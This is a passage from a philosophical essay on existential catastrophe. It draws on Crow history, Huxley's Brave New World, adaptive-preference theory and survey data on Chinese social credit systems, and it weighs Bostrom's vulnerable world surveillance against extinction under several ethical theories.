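So the objection is a good reason not to use "existential" as a measure of how bad an event is, but it doesn't show that every genocide threatens the whole species. Schuster and Woods also have a point about what gets studied. In March 2020 they found more than 7,000 papers on genocide in a database where Bostrom had earlier searched for "human extinction" and complained that the subject was neglected. They think writers on existential risk have largely ignored this research, although it concerns how people come to destroy one another.

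### Already living in the dystopia

Schuster and Woods draw on the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte, who argues in *Our Ancestors' Dystopia Now* (2017) that many Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have called a dystopia. Whyte observes that when other people imagine the worst effects of climate change, they list collapsing ecosystems, lost species, economic ruin, forced relocation and the break-up of cultures. Indigenous peoples have already suffered all of these under colonialism. The Crow fit the list closely, since they lost the buffalo and their livelihood in the same few years and most of their territory within a lifetime.

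This matters for definitions that count only future losses, such as Greaves's inequality, which measures losses from the present. If we apply it to the Crow in 1890, it leaves out the worst losses because they have already happened, and the only catastrophe left to avoid is losing what little remained. This is reasonable for deciding what to do next, because nobody can undo what happened in 1884. But someone who reads the measure as a full account of catastrophe will conclude that the most damaged peoples have the least to lose, and may ask them to give up more for everybody else's safety. Whyte raised a similar worry in a later essay, *Against Crisis Epistemology*, which argues that people who believe they face an unprecedented emergency have often used that belief to justify taking Indigenous land.

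Whyte's argument is also a reason to look for evidence among the many peoples who have survived the collapse of a whole social world. Bostrom says that we can't deal with existential risks by trial and error, since there would be no chance to learn from a mistake. That is true of extinction, but peoples who survive a social collapse can learn from it, and some of them want to learn from one another. When Lear spoke at the tribal college on the Crow reservation, the elders learned that he was Jewish and asked him how the Jews had avoided dying out. They told him they didn't know whether the Crow would still exist in fifty years.

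Future dangers are still just as serious, and a people that has survived one catastrophe can suffer another. The word "dystopia" also needs care, because Whyte uses it to judge the present by the ancestors' standards. Their descendants may share that judgment, but they may also love their lives.

### What has recovered

In *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*, Sherman asks what it means for a nation to go on when the concepts it has lived by for centuries are gone. Plenty Coups gave his own answer in Linderman's *Plenty-coups*, where he says that he wants his people to be healthy and "to become again the race they have been".

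The Crow have survived as a population, and some parts of their culture have returned in an altered form. They gave up the Sun Dance around 1875 and took it up again in 1941, learning the ceremony from the Shoshone, whom they had fought for territory in earlier generations. The old dance was a prayer for revenge, but people now dance mainly for health and for their families. The tribe also keeps a herd of buffalo again, though no one has to follow it to survive.

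Whether all this amounts to recovery depends on who is judging. Imagine a man who became a warrior in 1870 and values the old life at 100 and life on the reservation at 10. His great-granddaughter values the old life at 50, because of the raids and the children who died young, and her own life at 70. By his values, the Crow lost nine-tenths of what they had and never got it back, but by hers they have more than recovered.

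Her verdict doesn't make the conquest a benefit. To judge the conquest's effects, we would have to compare her life with the one she would have had without it. The Crow could have acquired hospitals and schools without losing more than nine-tenths of their land. Her verdict also doesn't undo what happened to him, since he had to live the new life while holding the old values.

The descendants' values shouldn't settle the matter alone. The government sent Crow children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own language, and it suppressed Crow ceremonies. If a people counts as recovered whenever its members are content by their present standards, a conqueror can bring about recovery by changing those standards, and a regime could do so deliberately. The warrior's values can't settle the matter alone either. Restoring his life would mean restoring the wars, and the Sioux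 and the Blackfeet would object. His way of life was also fairly recent. The ancestors of the Crow lived in farming villages with the Hidatsa until the late seventeenth century, and they got horses only in about 1730. By the standards of those farmers, the mounted buffalo hunters might have seemed to have lost their culture.

The two changes differ in how much say the Crow had in them. A people that revises its own values while its older ones are still there to argue with is doing what every living culture does. So it is reasonable to say that the Crow recovered as a people and that their culture recovered in part. The standard of 1870 did not return, but the Crow have regained some of the authority to decide what replaces it. This is a better sign of recovery than contentment, because a conqueror can fake contentment more easily.

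In 2020, the Field Museum in Chicago held its first exhibition with a Crow curator, Nina Sanders. She had spent a year struggling with museum staff over how the exhibition, on Crow women and warriors, should look and who should decide. At a celebration at the University of Chicago, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." He had the standing to apply the inherited concept in this new way. Lear, who was there, thinks that Plenty Coups would have understood if he had lived to see it, but that the warrior culture he was leaving had no way to think of Sanders's achievement as a coup. It took about a hundred years for the concept to gain this new use. Plenty Coups died in 1932, and Pretty Shield died in 1944, after some sixty years of a life she said she did not understand.

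## Brave New World: a regime its subjects approve of

Plenty Coups and Pretty Shield knew what the Crow had lost because they had grown up with it. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), hardly anyone misses what humanity has lost, because the government decides before people are born what they will want. If we judge catastrophes by the values of those affected, it is hard to see how such a regime could be a catastrophe.

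The novel's World State governs the Earth in the twenty-sixth century. It has ten Controllers, about two billion inhabitants and five castes, from the Alphas, who do the most demanding work, to the Epsilons, who do the most menial. Hatcheries grow its citizens in bottles. Technicians split one lower-caste egg into as many as ninety-six identical embryos and stunt the lowest castes by giving their embryos too little oxygen.

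Conditioning continues after birth. When eight-month-old Deltas crawl towards books and flowers, nurses set off sirens and give them electric shocks. The nurses repeat the lesson about two hundred times. Three nights a week for thirty months, sleeping Beta children hear recordings about how glad they are not to be clever, overworked Alphas or stupid Gammas. Adults have easy work, plenty of sex, no families to grieve for, and a drug called soma that cheers them up without a hangover. The regime rarely needs force. When some Deltas riot, the police spray them with soma vapour and play a soothing speech until they hug each other. The Controllers send persistent misfits to islands to live among others like them.

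A Beta woman who vaccinates embryos at the London hatchery may like her job, her friends and her weekends, and may never have wished for a different life. If people are harmed only when their aims are frustrated, the World State hasn't harmed her, because it gave her only aims that it could satisfy.

A few people in the novel do object. John, who grew up on a reservation in New Mexico reading Shakespeare, claims the right to be unhappy and eventually hangs himself. Centuries earlier, the founders of the World State machine-gunned eight hundred opponents who wanted a simpler life. By the values of these victims, the founding was a catastrophe. But suppose the last objector died centuries ago and everyone alive is like the Beta.

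### Desired dystopias

Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias into three kinds by how many of the people living in them want them. The following descriptions are from an entry on the EA Forum. An enforced dystopia has the support of only some people, such as the rulers, and North Korea is arguably a local example. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants to live as they do, but nobody can end it alone. The entry includes an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and help to kill anyone who refuses. Each person obeys for fear of the others. A desired dystopia is one that most of its people want, such as the World State.

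Ord's own examples of desired dystopias, which Convergence Analysis quotes, are worlds where humanity never recognises some important injustice, locks in a single fundamentalist religion, or unknowingly replaces itself with something much less valuable. He counts them as existential catastrophes because, like the life of the child whose parents never educated it, they fall far short of what they could have been. On this view, even an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress would qualify if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state.

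A classical utilitarian can therefore condemn the World State while accepting that the Beta is happy. The Controllers suppress most science and hold the population at two billion, so humanity never finds out how many people could live well, or how much better they could live. But this explanation applies too widely. According to the EA Forum entry, a utilitarian might also have to count as a dystopia a world in which everyone permanently enjoyed the life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries. Most readers of Huxley think the World State has a flaw that a comfortable, free society that had stopped growing would not have.

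### Adaptive preferences

One candidate is the way the Beta came to want her life. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if a lack of options has already shaped those wants. He distinguished this adjustment, which is unconscious, from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

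Amartya Sen used the idea to argue against measuring welfare by happiness or satisfied desire. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) he wrote that people in lasting deprivation learn to take pleasure in small mercies, and that it would be a mistake to count their losses as small because of this. He had earlier cited a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers but only 2.5% of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although widows were generally among the most deprived people in India.

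In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes village women in southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently not felt angry about this before a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. When asked what had changed most, they answered, "We are cleaner now." Nussbaum argues that habit, fear and low expectations can distort even what people wish for themselves, so a theory based on their preferences can't be used to identify the damage.

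The Beta doesn't quite fit Elster's account. The fox wanted the grapes first, whereas she never wanted anything that the World State withheld. Elster also treated deliberate manipulation by other people separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes adaptive preferences more broadly, as preferences that people unconsciously accommodate to "oppressive social conditions". This covers her only if we have already decided that her conditions are oppressive, so the idea of adaptive preferences can't show that she has reason to complain, although it can explain why she doesn't.

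Critics also object that the idea disrespects people's own judgement. A woman who gives her sons the best food because they will support her in old age may be making the best of bad options rather than undervaluing herself, and she might choose differently if she had a pension. Serene Khader has argued since 2011 that outsiders often mistake such bargains for distorted values. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), she criticises theories that call people autonomous only if their social conditions meet some moral standard. If autonomy is what protects people from interference for their own good, these theories deny that protection to the oppressed but not to the privileged. Rosa Terlazzo makes a related objection to Nussbaum's account. She argues that we owe people two kinds of respect, and that Nussbaum can show only one of them because she relies on an ideal of human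 functioning.

These objections are strong in the case of a poor villager, who usually knows much more about her life than a visiting philosopher does. They are weaker for the Beta, who isn't bargaining with anyone and whose teachers decided in advance what she would conclude. But they show that we can't dismiss her contentment just because it has causes, since a philosopher's love of independent thought has causes too, which may include his parents' deliberate efforts to instill it.

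### What she would want if she knew more

Another approach keeps the Beta's preferences as the standard but corrects them for ignorance and error. Richard Arneson's version, as Voorhoeve summarises it, measures each person's welfare by how far the world satisfies her "ideally rational, self-regarding preferences". Roughly, these are what she would want for herself if she had all the relevant information and reasoned calmly and without mistakes. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt similarly asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly imagined the relevant facts.

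Some of the World State's conditioning would probably fail Brandt's test. A Delta's fear of flowers comes from electric shocks that flowers don't give, so it might fade once he had handled enough flowers. It is harder to predict whether the Beta's satisfaction with her life would fade, because she holds few plainly false beliefs about it.

Huxley's characters don't settle the question either. John experiences both worlds and prefers the harsher one, where he grew up. His mother Linda, a Beta stranded on the reservation before he was born, longs for soma there. Once she is back in London, she takes it constantly until it kills her. Her time on the reservation wasn't a fair test of life outside the World State, since other women there had whipped her. Mustapha Mond, one of the Controllers, has read the forbidden books and was once a promising physicist. He defends the World State knowing what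 it gave up, though he sometimes misses science.

If informed people still prefer the way of life that first shaped them, more information won't reveal a single true preference. We could also give the imagined, better-informed Beta a different upbringing, but she would then be a different woman. Voorhoeve also says that each person should be able to recognise a good account of welfare as covering the things she wants for herself. The real Beta might regard her better-informed self's love of solitude and tragedy as an illness.

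### Goods that she doesn't miss

On objective-list theories, as Derek Parfit described them in *Reasons and Persons*, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Typical lists include knowledge, deep relationships, achievement and control over one's own life. The Beta has pleasure, health and company, but she has no history to read, nobody she could love for long, and no say in how she is governed. On most such lists she has lost a great deal, and her contentment makes up for only part of it.

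This verdict matches what most readers feel, but it depends on who writes the list, and Mond would put stability at the top. Peter Railton raised another worry in *Facts and Values* (1986), which is that it is strange to call something part of a person's good if it could never engage her in any way. The Beta would be bored and slightly disgusted if she had to spend her evenings with *Othello*, and it is hard to see what good it would do her.

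Parfit suggested combining the views, so that a good life consists in enjoying things worth enjoying. On this view, *Othello* would do the Beta no good now, but she still suffered a loss in the nursery, when the state removed her chance of ever enjoying it. I think this is the most convincing account of what happened to her, because it explains both why she is badly off and why giving her the missing goods wouldn't help.

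### Masters whom nobody resents

Political philosophers in the republican tradition locate the wrong in people's relations to each other, rather than in how their lives go. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if he never uses it, so the slave of a kindly master is still unfree. Isaiah Berlin had already observed that a prisoner doesn't become free by learning to want only what his cell contains. Pettit added in 2011 that a person facing open doors isn't free either if a doorkeeper can close them whenever he likes.

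The Controllers can send the Beta to an island at any time, and no court can stop them. They dominate her even when she is happy and approves of their power, because she doesn't control it. An advantage of this answer is that we don't have to tell her she is unhappy, mistaken or badly off.

The objection from domination leaves open how much domination matters. Someone could agree that the Controllers wrong everybody and still think that two billion contented lives make up for it. The objection also requires a master. Suppose the Controllers die and the hatcheries carry on automatically, with the same recordings and nobody able to alter them. Nobody would then hold arbitrary power over the Beta, but few people would think her situation had improved.

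### Approval of surveillance in China

No real government controls its subjects' wants as the World State does, but some governments report very high approval. Between February and April 2018, the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 people about China's social credit systems, which rate the trustworthiness of people and companies. The sample was representative of Chinese internet users aged 14 to 65 by age, gender and region. According to MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, 80% approved, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. About half of all respondents approved strongly.

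Most of them were thinking of something milder than a police state. More than 80% used a commercial scheme, which might let them rent things without a deposit, but only 7% knew that they belonged to a local government's pilot scheme. Even in places that had one, only 11% knew about it. Many also liked being able to check whether a restaurant was safe or a company was honest.

Support was strongest among wealthier, better-educated and urban people, who also had access to more of the benefits. This doesn't look like the resignation Sen described, in which the most deprived people learn to expect little. Closeness to the state doesn't explain the support either. *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, reports that Communist Party members were less likely than others to support the systems.

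Kostka later helped run a small experiment that came close to testing informed preferences. In 2019 she, Xu Xu and Xun Cao told some of 750 students at three leading universities that a social credit system could punish a citizen for criticising the government. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System* reports that this lowered support by 12%, or about 0.9 points on a ten-point scale where the average was 7.5. The effect was larger among students who had relied only on state media. The researchers read about 650 state media reports and found only one sentence about possible political repression.

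So ignorance accounts for some of the approval, but most of it remained after the students were informed. One short message gave them far less than the full information Arneson had in mind, and they may have doubted it or assumed they would never be punished themselves. At least ten local governments had in fact included rules for punishing petitioners or protesters in their systems, though most systems at the time did little more than share data between offices.

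### How much approval is insincere

Kostka acknowledges that people may have answered cautiously because they live under an authoritarian government. Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Now Out of Never* (1991) he used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. When pollsters later asked East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

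Kuran's model gives each person a threshold, which is the share of the population that must oppose the regime openly before she will too. Take ten citizens with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first protests whatever happens, which makes 10% of the population, and nobody joins him. But if a bad week lowers the second citizen's threshold from 20% to 10%, she joins, which makes 20%. The third then joins, then the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. A poll the week before would have found 90% support for the regime whether or not her threshold was about to fall.

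Researchers try to correct for falsified answers with list experiments. They give one random group a list of, say, three politicians and ask how many of them each person supports, but not which ones. A second group gets the same list with the country's ruler added. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that in January 2015 Russians supported 1.11 politicians on average without Putin on the list and 1.92 with him. The difference, 0.81, implies that 81% supported him, although no individual had revealed a view.

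The newest such study, from China, is *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026). It used a list of doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers, and added county or district officials to the list for one group. The table compares the answers to direct questions with the list estimates.

| Place and date | Subject | Asked directly | List estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, January 2015 | Support for Putin | 86% | 81% |
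| Russia, June 2022 | Support for Putin | 84% | 63% |
| Russia, June 2022 | Support for Fidel Castro | 54% | 40% |
| China, 2014 (direct) and 2015 (list) | Trust in local officials | 37.8% | 23.4% |

Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, although they can't rule out some falsification. His 2022 figures seem to show that about a fifth of Russians were lying. To check whether the method itself lowered the figures, they also asked about Castro, a dead Cuban leader whom Russians have little reason to lie about. His support fell too, by 14 points, and they conclude that people tend to undercount when a list gets longer. Lists also showed no clear hidden support for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2021.

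The Chinese gap is also uncertain, because the two figures come from different surveys and the direct question used a scale from 0 to 10, on which Li and colleagues counted 6 or more as trust. When asked directly, people with health insurance or a pension were more likely to say that they trusted local officials, but this relationship disappeared in the list data. Welfare programmes may therefore have earned less goodwill than the direct answers suggest. At the national level, *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) found that a majority of Chinese people trusted the central government even after correcting for exaggeration.

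None of these methods reaches people who won't talk to pollsters. The sociologist Grigory Yudin (2024), in *Why the Discussion of Putin’s Support Has Lost Its Meaning*, notes the common complaint that dissatisfied people refuse to take part. The evidence still suggests that a good deal of stated support in these countries is sincere, but it doesn't show whether people would hold the same opinions if the state hadn't controlled what they read.

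### When nobody wants to leave

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang report that giving university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet did not by itself lead them to seek out politically sensitive news. The experiment ran between 2015 and 2017. According to a 2018 draft by Chen and Yang, nearly half the students never used the tool that gave them access, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked news sites. Chen and Yang think the students did not seek out this news because they underestimated its value, not because they feared punishment.

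Some students also received newsletters and paid quizzes for four months. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, their reading of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They came to trust the Chinese government less and were more likely to plan to study abroad, but they were no more likely to plan to protest.

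Chen and Yang ask in their title whether China is more like Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or Huxley's novel. Censors have to ban books in Orwell's world but not in Huxley's, where nobody wants to read them. Chen and Yang found some of each. The students' demand was indeed low, but four months of encouragement raised it, so the censors had suppressed their curiosity without destroying it.

This difference matters for recoverability. A police state that people secretly hate can fall as quickly as Kuran's model predicts, because they already want to be rid of it. Suppose that a regime's control has a 2% chance of weakening each year, perhaps after a lost war or a disputed succession. If its subjects always take the opportunity, someone with sixty years to live has a 70% chance of outliving the regime, as in the North Korean example. If they want to take it only once in two hundred times, the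 annual chance of escape falls to 0.01%, and that person's chance of outliving the regime falls to 0.6%, even though the regime is no better at stopping people from leaving.

In one example from Huxley's novel, the Controllers let 22,000 Alphas run Cyprus by themselves. Within six years the Alphas were fighting a civil war. After it had killed 19,000 of them, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again.

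The World State has one weakness, which is that children don't inherit conditioning, so the nurses have to start again with every batch of infants. If the hatcheries stopped conditioning them, there would be a generation of unconditioned adults within about twenty years, which is faster than many real countries have recovered from a dictatorship. But only the ten Controllers both know of an alternative and could bring it about, so whether the World State lasts depends largely on what they want.

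The people already living there would also be hard to liberate. When John throws a hospital's supply of soma out of the window to free the Deltas, they attack him; by their values, the recovery he wants for them would be a catastrophe.

### Whether moral progress would fail the same tests

If we refuse to accept the Beta's approval of her own life, we may end up condemning every future whose people differ from us. An English Puritan of 1650 who visited present-day London would find the shops open on Sunday, few people going to church, and hardly anyone who minded. He could say that Londoners have adapted to a godless society, that they would be horrified if they knew the truth about God, and that they lack the most important good on any list. These three arguments have the same form as the ones against the World State. Most of us think he would be wrong about religious freedom, and our descendants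 may be right about something that would horrify us.

The Puritan would have more trouble with an argument from domination, since Londoners can vote out their government and he is free to preach to them. Londoners also came to their values differently from the Beta. Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that people's acceptance of a power doesn't help to justify it if that power produced the acceptance. The Beta's contentment comes directly from the government it is supposed to justify. English people, however, became more tolerant over three centuries of argument in which defenders of intolerance could publish too, and for much of that time had the law on their side.

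This distinction is a matter of degree. Democratic states also teach children that slavery is wrong before they are old enough to consider the arguments, and few people object. Asking whether people would keep their values after learning how they got them may not help, because conditioning can also shape how they respond to that knowledge. In the novel's opening chapters, a group of students pass this test when the hatchery's director shows them exactly how conditioning works and they admiringly write it all down.

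Ord avoids part of the problem, because he condemns a society for being locked in to something much worse than it could have had, not just for being different. A society that is wrong but still open to argument may correct itself. The Controllers, however, keep the Bible in a safe and suppress a biology paper because it might make intelligent people doubt that happiness is the highest good.

Yet permanence isn't always bad either. Germany's constitution of 1949, written four years after the Nazis fell, forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. The drafters wanted these values to hold even if a future majority rejected them. Unlike the Beta, Germans can still read the arguments against this clause and campaign for a new constitution. But someone who approves of the clause and condemns the Controllers can't object to entrenching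 values as such. She also has to say that human dignity is worth entrenching and a caste system isn't.

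## Watching everyone to prevent extinction: how ethical theories rank the two

In Huxley's novel, people accept the World State after a nine-year war with anthrax bombs, because by then they want safety more than anything. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked whether a real civilisation might face a similar choice. If a new invention let almost anyone destroy a city, or the whole world, the only way to survive might be to watch everybody all the time. But a government that could do this would have much of what it needed to become a permanent police state. Ethical theories disagree about which of these two dangers is worse.

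### An invention we can't take back

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. We have no way to uninvent a technology once it has been drawn.

His main example is an alternative history in which an atomic bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the alternative history, governments could have banned nuclear physics, but somebody would have leaked the secret or rediscovered it. They could have confiscated all the glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed.

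The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this present condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

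He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He set the threshold far below extinction because he thinks people could reasonably accept drastic measures to prevent much less severe catastrophes. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

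### The freedom tag

To show what intensive surveillance could look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they come in and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human overseers watch the officers. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of global output.

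He does not recommend building it. He argues that the hypothesis gives us a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but he declines to say whether that reason outweighs the reasons against. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else guarded and bland. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, because the government might never let anyone try an alternative. His argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, so it does not support stopping people from telling jokes about the president.

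A system for watching everyone would take many years to build, but instructions for a terrible weapon could spread in days, so the system might have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on. As one safeguard, he suggests making the system work only with the permission of several independent bodies. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

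### Huemer's blank space

The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer reaches a similar conclusion by a more general argument in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020). He observes that technologies tend to become more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can turn almost any of them to bad ends. If this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything. Most people would never do so, but among eight billion, somebody will think it is a good idea.

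He also roughly estimates how many lives are at stake. If humanity lasts another million years, with eight billion people at a time living for eighty years each, 100 trillion people have yet to live. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives, although most people would find it ridiculous to worry about such a small risk.

Huemer considers three responses. We could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, but we may not recognise them in time. We could build defences, but destroying things is usually easier than protecting them. Or we could monitor everyone constantly, government officials above all, so that others can step in when somebody starts trying to end the world. He also lists a fourth option, "A better alternative", which he leaves blank and asks his readers to fill in.

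Huemer says he chose his title to attract clicks, but he sees no interesting argument for concentration camps or for banning criticism of the government. Neither he nor Bostrom prefers tyranny to extinction. They raise the question of how much risk of tyranny we should accept to reduce the risk of extinction.

### Abuse, error and gentler measures

One reader told Huemer that the state has been history's best tool for small groups who wanted to ruin whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but replied that we would still need a way to deal with a lone destroyer. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the objection further. It argues that a world surveillance state could do its job only while it stayed in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent, find scapegoats, suppress any invention that might create rivals, and keep the most dangerous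 weapons for itself. On Econlib in 2008, Caplan applied his worry about world government to people who want one to deal with global catastrophic risks.

Commenters on the forum essay fairly objected that it treats Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation. One suggested that humanity might need unusually strong surveillance only during a dangerous period. That is possible, but somebody would have to switch the system off, and the tags used to find bomb-makers can also be used to find members of a resistance movement.

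The system would also make mistakes. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. Suppose the tags flag 99% of them and wrongly flag 0.1% of everyone else. Then the system misses 80 destroyers and gives the police a list of about eight million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that, once a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people to stop one plotter. Locking up everyone on this list would mean ten times as many innocent people per plotter, and 80 destroyers would still be free. If each of the 8,000 could end the world and tried to, keeping the total risk to 2% would require the chance of missing any one of them to be no more than one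 in 400,000. Most of them would lack the skill or the patience, so the system could miss a larger share, but it would still have to be very accurate.

Some people doubt that the danger is growing. When Bostrom released his paper, the economist Robin Hanson wrote in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see data showing that small groups could do more damage than before. He also worried that reasoning from very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy, much as hard cases are said to make bad law.

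Bostrom suggests some less drastic protections, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA, so that nobody else needs a machine to make it, and having laboratories check the backgrounds of people who do dangerous work. He warns that these would cover only some threats. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* relies more on protective technology, such as vaccines that cost less per dose than a weapon costs per infection. A commenter replied that after a vaccine is invented, much work remains to get it to everyone, whereas a weapon may need to be used only once.

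In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that we know roughly where the black balls are. He also wants fewer people to wish for the end of the world, and he thinks totalitarianism creates many of those who do. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence for the effect, but if Ćirković is right, a surveillance system that became oppressive would create more of the people it was meant to catch.

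### The total view

On the total view, the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, so extinction is an enormous catastrophe. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2021) imagines ten billion people living very good hundred-year lives at any one time for the next billion years. Raising the probability of that future by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving a billion lives for certain.

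On this view, a permanent world police state is a catastrophe if it greatly lowers total welfare. It is worse than extinction only if the lives under it are, on the whole, not worth living, in which case every further generation adds to the harm. If those lives are even slightly worth living, extinction is worse, because their total welfare is above zero.

On the total view, the size of the population matters too. A police state with ten times as many people, each with a tenth of the welfare they would have had in freedom, would be as good as the free future, so its rise would be no loss. Few people can accept this, though a utilitarian may answer that no real police state would have that many people. Greaves also mentions people who think early extinction would be good even by that standard, because of what humans do to other animals. They would also have to rank extinction above a police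 state that kept its factory farms, unless its human subjects were happy enough to make up for the harm to animals.

### Person-affecting views

According to person-affecting views, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Jan Narveson wrote in *Moral Problems of Population* (1973) that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. People who never exist lose nothing, so on these views the trillions of missing lives in Huemer's sum don't count.

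Extinction is still a catastrophe if it kills eight billion people who wanted to live. It would be much less of one if everybody became infertile and died in old age, although the last generation might be lonely and discouraged.

A police state harms the people alive when it takes over. People born later under the regime would not otherwise have existed, as in the towns where the Inquisition was active, so if their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the regime made them worse off. On the strictest person-affecting view, a regime that lasts a million years may therefore be hardly worse than one that lasts eighty.

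Most people who hold such views add that it is bad to create someone whose life will be miserable. A cruel enough regime would then do more harm the longer it lasted, while extinction would harm only the people alive when it happens. So, as on the total view, the ranking depends largely on whether life under the regime is worth living.

### Suffering-focused views

Some people think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. In the most extreme version of this view, negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts. Painless extinction would then not be a catastrophe, because it would prevent all future human suffering.

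In *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik argued that even a negative utilitarian might want to prevent pandemics and nuclear wars. He reasoned that most such disasters would leave survivors in a more hostile world, who might race to build advanced AI carelessly, which could cause vast suffering. In 2015 he added that he had become less hopeful about this argument, mainly because some of these disasters, such as an engineered disease, had a real chance of killing everyone, which most readers would consider the best reason to prevent them. He made an exception for AI, because he expected most AI systems that replaced humanity to spread suffering through the galaxy.

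Under negative utilitarianism, a police state is worse than extinction if it contains any suffering, but it is not necessarily worse than a free society. A regime that kept humans few in number, on one planet, and supplied with drugs that kept them content might contain less suffering than a free civilisation spread across thousands of worlds. A negative utilitarian could therefore condemn North Korea but prefer the World State of Huxley's Brave New World to most free futures. Milder suffering-focused views also give some weight to happiness, or to people's wish to go on living, so they can count extinction as a catastrophe.

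### Freedom from domination

Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit object to having even a kind master, so they can easily condemn a permanent world police state whose subjects are contented. Extinction is a harder case because it would eliminate domination entirely. Republicans can still count it as a catastrophe because they don't aim only to minimise domination. They value people living together as equals, and extinction would put an end to free lives.

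The republican view doesn't rule out all surveillance. If anybody could make a nuclear bomb from a battery and a sheet of glass, every neighbour would have the power to kill you whenever he liked, which is itself a kind of domination. Rawls likewise allowed limits on liberty needed to prevent a worse loss of liberty. But whoever can turn on a standby surveillance system already has power over everyone, even if he never uses it. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that such a system, once built, would be hard to dismantle and too tempting to leave alone. Dividing control of it among several bodies would satisfy a republican only if citizens could remove the people who ran them.

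The ranking depends on how much priority a theory gives to freedom. If nothing can outweigh domination, the police state is worse than extinction. Patrick Henry reportedly demanded liberty or death in 1775, but he was speaking only for himself. Someone who chose death for the whole world would overrule everyone who preferred to live under a tyrant and hope for better, which seems inconsistent with a liberal's respect for individual choice. A liberal who gives freedom great but limited weight can therefore say that extinction is worse, except where the regime is extremely cruel.

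### A Thomist view

Riedener applies the ideas of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, to a case in which humanity destroys itself and leaves no intelligent successor. He finds three objections to such an extinction, none of which requires adding up welfare.

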